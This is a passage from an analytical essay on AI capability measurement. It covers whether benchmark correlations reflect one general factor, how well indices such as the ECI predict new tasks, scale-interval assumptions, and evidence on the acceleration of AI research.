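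Even a perfect correlation with model size would not rule out a general ability. More parameters might raise a single ability that raises every score, or they might improve 19 separate abilities directly. Controlling for size would weaken the correlations between scores in either case. Kearns accepts that such observational data cannot establish causation.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of investment, since it leaves out the training data and everything developers do after the initial training. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used results from the same source, a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that a model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, about twice as much as its architecture. They think the submitter stands in for unrecorded differences in data, computing power and training methods. Developers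 can buy all of these with money, so part of the correlation that remains after controlling for size could still come from spending.

#### Release date

Later models are better at nearly everything, which alone would make scores correlate. Krakauer tested how much of the correlation this explains, using 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance. After he removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, it explained 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71.

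Models released at about the same time still differ in how well they do across tests in general. This is evidence that the factor doesn't only reflect release date. The factor could still reflect budget, because companies that release models in the same month may have spent very different amounts.

### What Claudiness is evidence for

If developers pay for abilities separately, their priorities should show in the scores. Epoch AI's second component, which it named "Claudiness", may reflect such priorities. Its largest positive weights are 0.42 for The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and 0.37 and 0.35 for two tests of operating a computer. Its largest negative weights are −0.35 for understanding video, −0.28 for a test of visual physics and −0.26 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Claude models score highest on this component, and the five lowest-scoring models are all from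 OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

Epoch AI thinks this matches what the public knows about Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic worked on models that write software and use computers over many steps. It did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at it. Epoch AI regards the component as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world.

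That seems about right. The component has borderline statistical significance, and it contradicts only the extreme version of the deep world, in which developers can adjust only one ability. A less extreme version, with a strong general ability and some room for specialisation, would produce one large component and one small one, as Epoch AI found. But the contingent world would produce them too, if developers had different budgets and Anthropic spent an unusual share of its own on software. The later finding that Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software engineering but behind it overall also fits both accounts.

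### How many dimensions the scores have

One might hope to choose between the two worlds by counting factors, with one factor indicating a deep world and many a contingent one. Researchers have obtained very different counts:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | One general factor and one narrower one |
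| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Five factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | One general factor and six narrower ones |

Burnell and colleagues named their factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Their factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to having so few AI models. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but could not fit an acceptable model with all four. They kept one narrower factor, which combines reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

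Hardy and colleagues made the most careful comparison, testing six possible structures on repeated samples of answers to individual questions. One structure had a single factor, another had six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, and a third let those six factors correlate. The other three combined a general factor with benchmark factors in different ways. The researchers preferred a structure in which every question depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark.

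Their results show why the choice is difficult. The structure with six unrelated factors predicted held-out answers as well as the preferred one, scoring 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The single-factor structure scored 0.90. The six unrelated factors, however, could not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but scored only 0.77 on held-out answers, a sign that it had fitted noise.

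Hardy and colleagues also randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks and found that flexible structures still fitted well. Every structure left related errors between some pairs of questions unexplained. A factor named after a benchmark may therefore reflect something other than the ability the benchmark is supposed to test, such as the format of its questions.

A 2026 extension of the ECI describes each model by four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people as test-takers. Including them makes a single dimension harder to defend, because most people find the puzzles easy and the graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. But only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have results, and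 repeated fits consistently produced the same four abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors.

#### Why the counts differ

The ADeLe Team, which has proposed rating tasks on 18 predefined abilities, gives two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that the models keep changing. If all the models of one generation have an ability, or all lack it, the ability does not contribute to the differences between them, so factor analysis cannot find it. The second is that researchers have used too narrow a range of tests.

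Krakauer offers an example of the first reason. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that, when reasoning models arrived. He thinks models are becoming more specialised but considers the data too few to confirm this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the 64% figure provides very little evidence.

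Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets them as signs of specialised groups of abilities that the general factor had hidden, but they are mostly a mathematical consequence of removing the component. Because that component weights the five benchmarks about equally, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its expected level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The average correlation then has to be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. They include 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks.

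The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. The two claims are compatible if each factor is a way in which models differ. Suppose every model is better at trivia than at spatial puzzles by the same large margin. All of them are jagged, but the gap doesn't distinguish one model from another, so it adds no factor.

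For the same reason, we cannot tell the deep world from the contingent one by counting factors. Thomson's 100 independent skills produce one factor, and so do the ten unrelated abilities in the budget example. Conversely, van der Maas and colleagues point out that researchers who believe in a general intelligence routinely find several factors below it. A better estimate of the number of factors would improve predictions, but it would not show why the scores move together.

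### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what they predict when someone changes one ability and leaves everything else alone. Suppose that a developer takes two copies of a model, trains one of them on coding until it scores 12 points higher, and then gives both copies a set of other tests. With the numbers from the examples above, the trained copy should gain the following on the other tests:

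| Explanation | Average gain on the other tests |
|---|---|
| One ability that all the tests depend on equally | 12 points |
| Thomson's overlapping skills | 6 points |
| Mutualism | 2 points |
| Separate abilities with a shared budget | None |

The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but the patterns are more general. In Thomson's model the gains should be uneven. If the training improved a single skill, about half of the other tests would rise by the full 12 points and the rest would not change. Under mutualism the gains should be small and widespread, and they should appear only if the model keeps learning the other subjects afterwards. The small effect matters for people too. Psychologists often find that training one ability does little for others, and van der Maas and colleagues note that mutualism needs only weak links.

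If coding practice had no effect on other scores, that would rule out the deep world as Epoch AI describes it, but not a common cause of Spearman's kind, because the practice might raise only the part of the coding score that is specific to that test. Similarly, someone who practises typing gets faster at typing without becoming more intelligent. To test for a common cause directly, researchers would have to identify the supposed cause and then change it.

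Making a model larger and training it on everything would raise all the scores under every explanation, so it can't show which explanation is right. Testing one model repeatedly during training has the same problem. If the training material covers mathematics, coding and science at once, the scores will rise together even if the abilities are unrelated. Researchers would have to vary the mixture, for example by training several models of the same size with different shares of code and mathematics. If the correlation is contingent on the training mixture, moving a fixed budget from one subject to the other should raise one score and lower the other, whereas if it reflects a deep shared ability, the move should make little difference to either.

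In these experiments, the copy not trained on coding should receive the same amount of additional training on general material. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of coding with the effect of more training. Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others, which could hide a real transfer of skill. And if the coding exercises and the other tests use the same answer format, the model may improve on those tests because it has learned the format.

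Researchers can also disable parts of a network and see which scores fall, a deliberate version of the brain damage that Jensen and Eysenck discussed. If disabling one part lowered every score in proportion to its loading on the general factor, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism. If each part affected a different, partly overlapping group of tests, the result would favour Thomson's theory. The part would have to do something more specific than reading the question, because a model that cannot read would fail every test whichever theory is correct.

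Epoch AI proposes a test that does not require training a model, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer had prepared for, and check whether its scores follow the general factor. In the deep world, where a shared ability makes scores move together, they should. The test is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests are probably a biased selection.

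#### Evidence from training methods

Hardy and colleagues compared models that had received different kinds of training after pretraining. Models tuned for chat and instruction following scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 1.82 units on the latent variable's scale. They scored 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. The gain on IFEval was very stable across repeated samples of questions, but the loss on MuSR was much less stable.

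If the training caused these differences, it raised one ability without raising the others, as we would expect in the contingent world. But nobody assigned the training methods at random, and people who prepare a model for chat may also choose different base models and different data. Hardy and colleagues could control for only some of these choices. The models are also small and old by current standards. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks no longer tested the reasoning and multi-step work that newer models can do.

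Newer models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Developers have invested heavily in practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this investment stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, since a company has less reason to buy separate environments for law and accounting if practice in one improves the other. The evidence is still indirect, because even if reinforcement learning transfers very well between tasks, a developer might buy both environments because a small direct gain is worth the price.

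The two-copy experiment would measure that transfer if the trained copy practised in only one environment. Epoch AI expects that if the transfer is small, AI models will keep improving at most things, but only as long as developers can pay for each improvement separately.

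## How well the factor predicts tasks it was not built from

Instrumentalists do not need to explain why scores are correlated, but they need the factor to predict results that were not used to build it. How hard this is depends on how much the forecaster already knows about the task.

A missing score on an included benchmark is the easiest to predict. Epoch AI has already estimated the benchmark's difficulty and slope from other models' results, so a forecaster only needs to put the new model's capability into the equation. For a held-out benchmark, which was not used in the fit, the forecaster must first estimate the difficulty and slope from a few results. Suppose GPT-5, with an index value of 150, scores 20% on such a benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra, at 169, scores 60%. The logistic curve through these two results has a slope of 0.094 and a difficulty of 164.7, and it predicts 71% for Claude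 Fable 5.2, at 174. If noise had raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 65%, the prediction would be 76%.

Scores are much harder to predict on a new kind of task that no AI model has attempted, because its difficulty is unknown. With a slope of 0.1, Fable 5.2 should score 92% if the difficulty is 150 and 7% if it is 200, and the index gives no way to tell which is right. It predicts only that models with higher values will do better. To predict a score, a forecaster has to estimate the task's difficulty some other way, for example from how long people take to do it or from a description of it.

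The factor does well on the easiest kind of prediction, which is filling in a model's hidden answers when other models' answers to the same questions are available. Hardy and colleagues' single-factor structure scored 0.90 on this task.

### Holding out whole tasks

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns ran a harder test. He removed each of his 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in turn, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used those abilities to predict scores on the removed task. He used the lowest 80% of the removed task's scores to link it to the abilities, then tested the predictions on the highest 20%. The test therefore resembles forecasting stronger models' results from those of weaker ones.

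Kearns compared three predictors. The simplest uses model size alone. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, summarise the other scores by principal components, and Kearns used five of these. His own structured capabilities model has five factors, lets model size influence them, and treats part of every score as measurement error.

| Predictor | Average error, lowest 80% | Average error, highest 20% |
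|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size | 1.699 | 3.561 |

These are mean squared errors on a transformed scale, so they don't translate directly into percentage points. All three predictors did worse on the highest scores, partly because Kearns selected those scores for being high. Some of them were therefore high by luck, which no method could have predicted.

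Kearns's model had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the average errors could easily be chance (p = 0.637). His significance test treats the two sets of errors as if they came from unrelated tasks. Comparing the methods task by task, using his published errors, gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the difference between the averages comes from one task, Temporal sequences. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for Kearns's model and 0.99 for observational scaling laws.

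The comparison with model size is more informative. Both methods predicted better than size on all 19 tasks, so results on other tasks contain a good deal of information about the held-out task that size does not. Most of that information may lie in the first principal component alone, which accounted for at least 73% of the variance in every run, although Kearns did not test how well it predicts without the other four components.

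Kearns's results support the instrumentalist only for new benchmarks of a familiar kind. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from one collection. He also had about 3,500 scores to learn how the abilities relate to each held-out task, whereas someone who has just released a benchmark may have a dozen.

### Predicting from what a question demands

The ECI treats a benchmark as a unit, so it can't predict which questions a model will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, but we can't tell from that average whether it will solve a particular problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from individual questions instead.

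The paper introduces 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The last two rubrics cover volume and atypicality, which can make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Ten easy sums give more chances for a mistake than one, and a model is less likely to have memorised an unusual question during training.

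A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on those questions. The results give each model a level for each ability. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail, because the question demands 4 on the second ability and the model's level is only 2. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on each model's successes and failures, with the demand ratings as its input.

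Accuracy here is the probability that the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. In the ADeLe team's published figures, accuracy on new questions from familiar tasks ranged from 0.775 for Davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, to 0.882 for GPT-4o. On tasks absent from the predictor's training data, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.851. The average over the 15 models fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. These figures are lower than Hardy and colleagues' 0.90, but this predictor had no access to other models' answers to the question.

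Zhou and colleagues compared their demand ratings with two kinds of baseline. One predicts success from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's text. The other is a language model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success from the text itself. The demand ratings predicted success better than both, and their advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is probably because a predictor working from text can learn shortcuts that don't help on other benchmarks, such as a phrase that appears in one benchmark's hard questions.

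Neither baseline is a general factor, so the comparison doesn't show that 18 numbers predict better than one. The ADeLe Team argues that any single dimension, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, has limited predictive power. A fair test would combine the ratings into one difficulty score per question, give each model one ability score, and measure how much predictive accuracy fell on new tasks. If it hardly fell, an instrumentalist would have good reason to keep the single number, which is easier to estimate.

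Another limitation of this study is that its new tasks were written questions from existing benchmarks. The most capable of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which has an index value of 143. The results don't show whether the rubrics would work as well for a model that spends days operating software.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR estimates difficulty from human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe its method as item response theory with an outside anchor. METR had people and AI models attempt 228 software tasks. In the simplest version of the statistics that Nguyen and Fithian consider the best baseline, a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

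log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where α differs between AI models and β is the same for all of them. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. If β were 0.6, GPT-4 would complete 23% of tasks that take people 16 minutes.

A forecaster can use this equation for a task that no AI model has attempted, if someone has timed people on it. The ECI doesn't use human times, which is why it can combine many different benchmarks but can't predict scores on an untried one. Nguyen and Fithian tested several versions of the equation by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting them to part of the data and predicting the rest. Versions that let difficulty rise unevenly with human time predicted better than the straight-line version. But every task in METR's data was relevant to software engineering, and a program scored the results.

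METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The original time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

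The AI models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The general factor describes differences between models, so these results don't refute it. If every model fails at designing evaluations, the task may just be very difficult, like a benchmark on which all scores are near zero. The results would count against the factor if some models succeeded and they were not the ones with high index values. But a forecaster who took a long time horizon to mean that a model could do a researcher's job would have been badly wrong.

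#### From the index to real work

One comparison suggests that such errors can be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a critic of fast-progress forecasts, compared horizons that people had derived from models' ECI values with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

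Errors in METR's human times are unlikely to account for a gap this large. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as big as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The companies may define success or measure time differently from METR, which could account for more of the gap. Dividing by 33 would correct a forecast only if the gap were the same for every model. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so a fixed correction would soon be out of date.

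### Why unusual tasks are hard to find

A demanding test of the factor needs tasks that developers have not prepared their models for. Outsiders can't easily identify these tasks without seeing the training data. The atypicality rubric only partly solves this problem, because it rates how unusual a question seems, and a developer may have bought thousands of examples of a seemingly unusual kind of question.

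Publicity for the benchmarks that the best models fail can also make the factor seem much less accurate than it is. Suppose researchers create 20 unusual benchmarks, and the factor's predictions are right on average, with scores scattered around them with a standard deviation of 10 points. If only the three results furthest below the predictions became well known, readers would see an average shortfall of about 15 points and conclude that the factor fails on unusual tasks. Once a benchmark is well known, developers also have a reason to train for it, so it stops being unusual.

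Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing tasks for some property other than their results. METR's judgment tasks, for example, have answers that no program can check, whereas reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. Progress on WeirdML, where models work without external tools, did not accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working without tools, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

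### Goodman's riddle

Even if the factor predicted every known benchmark perfectly, the results would fit more than one generalization. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this general problem with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, and is therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds not examined before t.

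Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, finds the same structure in AI testing. A model that does well on a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every score, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current cases.

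The general capability factor has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose all the benchmarks in an index consist of self-contained questions whose answers a program can check. "Models with higher values are better at general reasoning" and "models with higher values are better at answering questions of this format" then fit the data equally well. Only the first implies that those models will also be better at designing an evaluation or judging a philosophical argument. Adding another hundred benchmarks of the same format would make the index more precise, but it would not help decide between the two descriptions.

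Goodman's solution was to project the predicates that people have projected successfully before, such as "green" but not "grue". This works less well for benchmarks. "Reasoning" has a long record of successful projection, but mostly for people, and a person who can answer hard questions about supplied texts can usually learn to find the texts too. "Answering questions of this format" is also a much more natural predicate than "grue", because developers train models on such questions.

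### Justifying the step to a new task

Realists expect a capability that causes good results on familiar tasks to cause good results on the new task too. This requires that the capability exists and that the new task depends on it. Lung capacity is real and helps people run, swim and cycle, but we would not expect it to help them play chess. Even if realists proved that general capability exists, they would need separate evidence that designing evaluations depends on it. Realism would have a practical advantage if researchers found the mechanism behind the capability, because they could then check whether it was active while a model worked on the new task.

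Instrumentalists rely on the factor's track record in similar cases, but Goodman's riddle arises again over which cases count as similar. Designing an evaluation resembles writing software in its subject and judging an essay in how people grade it. The factor's record with software may support a different prediction about the new task than its record with essays. An instrumentalist can treat the choice between them as an empirical question and record how accurate predictions remain after each kind of change. The ADeLe Team's figures provide such a record for written questions, where changing the task reduces accuracy only a little. For the change from checkable benchmarks to work inside a company, the record is poor and consists of a few comparisons like Naam's.

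Reynolds asks for evidence at each step of the argument and lists four common sources. Testers can sample the target cases directly, vary a feature that might matter to see whether results change, use background knowledge about which differences are likely to be harmful, or repeat a study with new kinds of question, models or workplaces. For example, a tester could separate "general reasoning" from "answering questions of this format" by giving models the same legal problems with and without the relevant texts, and as both multiple-choice questions and open requests.

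Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each of two steps may not be good evidence for the two combined. Suppose that, across a set of AI models, index values correlate with time horizons at 0.7, and time horizons correlate with the quality of research work at 0.7. The correlation between index values and research quality could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If the two studies used different models or different kinds of work, their results place no limit on it. Reynolds therefore compares adjacent studies on the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A shared label such as "legal reasoning" or "the model" can hide a mismatch in any of these.

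As an example of a plausible inference that failed, he cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools retrieve real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The inference from the index to work inside AI companies has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon predicted METR's results well, but METR measured time horizons on its own software tasks, and neither study sampled that work.

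Reynolds does not claim to solve Goodman's riddle. Someone still has to decide which differences are worth testing, using background knowledge that may be wrong. His approach also reduces the need for the general factor. Testers who can sample the new task directly can use those results, and may need the index only to estimate how untested models would compare. When the model does not exist yet or the task is too dangerous to try, testers lack the best source of evidence. They have to rely on varied versions of the tasks they can run, and on some account of why the remaining differences should not matter.

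## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability

A forecaster needs expected scores, or at least the order of the models, to predict how a model will do on a new task. Saying that AI progress is speeding up requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between models. If the best model's ECI value rises by 8 points one year and 15 the next, the rate of progress has nearly doubled only if a point represents the same amount of capability at both places on the scale.

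### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what people can conclude from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which scratches which, and put topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. By direct measurement, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum, so equal steps in rank stand for very unequal differences in hardness.

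On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

The ECI is not a ratio scale, since Epoch AI chose its zero point. But claims about speed need only an interval scale, because "twice as fast" is a ratio of two differences, so the zero point and the unit cancel out.

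The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have never shown that mental abilities have intervals. On his account, an attribute is measurable only if it has quantitative structure, which means that differences in it add up as lengths do. Whether an ability has this structure is an empirical question, but psychologists mostly assumed that it does. Stevens had made this easy by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, a definition that covers almost any scoring system. Michell called psychometrics pathological because he thought its practitioners had not tested this assumption and had disguised the omission.

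His criticism also applies to the ECI. The fit assumes that capability is a position on a line, and no step in it could show that AI models can only be ranked.

### How the link function sets the intervals

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. An analyst has to choose a link function to turn these scores into capabilities. The logistic curve in the ECI's equation is symmetrical. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), rises slowly from 0 and approaches 100% quickly. The log-log curve, e^(−e^(−x)), does the reverse.

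| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

If the models came out a year apart, progress in the second year was 1.4, 2.0 or 2.7 times as fast as in the first, depending on the curve. The scores can't be used to choose between the three curves, because all of them reproduce the scores exactly. The models rank in the same order under each curve because every link function rises from left to right, so a higher score always means a higher capability. But the ratio of the gaps depends on how the curve bends, which the analyst chose.

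Adding benchmarks helps determine the intervals on the scale only with a further assumption. The ECI lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, but gives all their curves the same basic shape. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% must therefore reflect the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. If this is true, the overlapping results restrict the intervals considerably. If analysts assume only that a more capable model has a higher expected score on each benchmark, as in Mokken scaling, they recover only the order of the models.

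Much of what the index shows is how the models rank. Its values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look similar. But ranks are a poor measure of how fast ability improves, because a developer who released ten small upgrades instead of one large one would seem to have made ten times as much progress.

The case for treating equal steps as equal gains in ability is stronger for the Rasch model than for the ECI. All questions in the Rasch model have the same slope, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 2.7, on every question. The ECI's slopes differ between benchmarks, so ten more points multiply a model's odds of a right answer by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

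The Rasch model's intervals concern only the odds of answering questions correctly. A student who gets 75% on a mathematics test has odds of 3 to 1, and one who gets 50% has even odds. It doesn't follow that the first student is three times as good at mathematics. Michell also noticed a paradox. If test-takers made no random errors, each would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it, and the results would reveal only an order. The intervals therefore come from the randomness in the answers, so cleaner data would contain less information about quantity.

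### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one on the Akaike criterion in 90% of the samples.

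A sudden break in the trend would remain under most changes of scale. Smoothly stretching the index around its April 2024 level would multiply the speeds just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 1.85. A smooth change of scale can remove a gradual acceleration, however, as a logarithmic axis straightens exponential growth. The data do not clearly show whether the acceleration was sudden or gradual. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

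The scale itself might also change abruptly if the benchmarks that cover its upper part differ in kind from those below, which is the basis of a rival explanation. In 2024 researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began training models to reason at length. The new benchmarks may have weighted the index towards the skills the new models were best at. The fit would then give the newer models higher estimates of general capability and the newer benchmarks steeper slopes.

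Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep if the analyst removes the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. A steeper slope does not by itself raise a model's value, because the equation accounts for it. But if the true slopes are twice as steep and the penalty keeps the estimate at 1.5 times, the fit has to stretch the gaps between newer models by about a third to reproduce their scores. This could explain some of the acceleration, but not all of it.

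Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, has not accelerated. That fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with Epoch AI's point about working without tools.

METR's time horizons also accelerated by 40% in October 2024, but they may have the same problem. METR combined very short software tasks with longer ones, and models' total scores began rising faster at about the point where the models had mastered the short tasks. Longer tasks may separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply because they contain many steps. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on 20-step tasks from 12% to 36%.

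This evidence is far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes for reasons unrelated to a tilt. Comparing developers provides another check. If the scale were simply stretched above a certain level, every developer's models should appear to improve faster once they pass it. nostalgebraist (2024), a pseudonymous writer, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models passed through the same range of the index that year without speeding up. This counts against a simple stretch, but not against a tilt towards reasoning, which would favour whichever company trained for reasoning first.

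Epoch AI remains confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor, though it finds the factor hard to interpret. The Bayesian fit that Barry describes still fits a logistic curve to every benchmark, so its credible intervals don't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A company's safety commitments can depend on such a ratio. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

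On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of that speed, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen of its employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

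The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this could be because earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally and so inflates its scores.

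METR based its overall judgement on the AECI and other evidence, but outsiders can't check much of that other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR have some reason to believe the estimate even if the AECI's intervals are doubtful, but they have little except the AECI with which to verify it.

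The shape of the curve is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data were fitted quite well by a jump at Mythos, a new family of Anthropic models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could defensibly be read as showing a single jump and no change in speed. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and notes that including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

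nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which also appears in the public ECI, may be the one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Each company sped up about twofold once, and the first time nobody credited AI assistance. This explanation accepts that the acceleration was real and disputes only its cause. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

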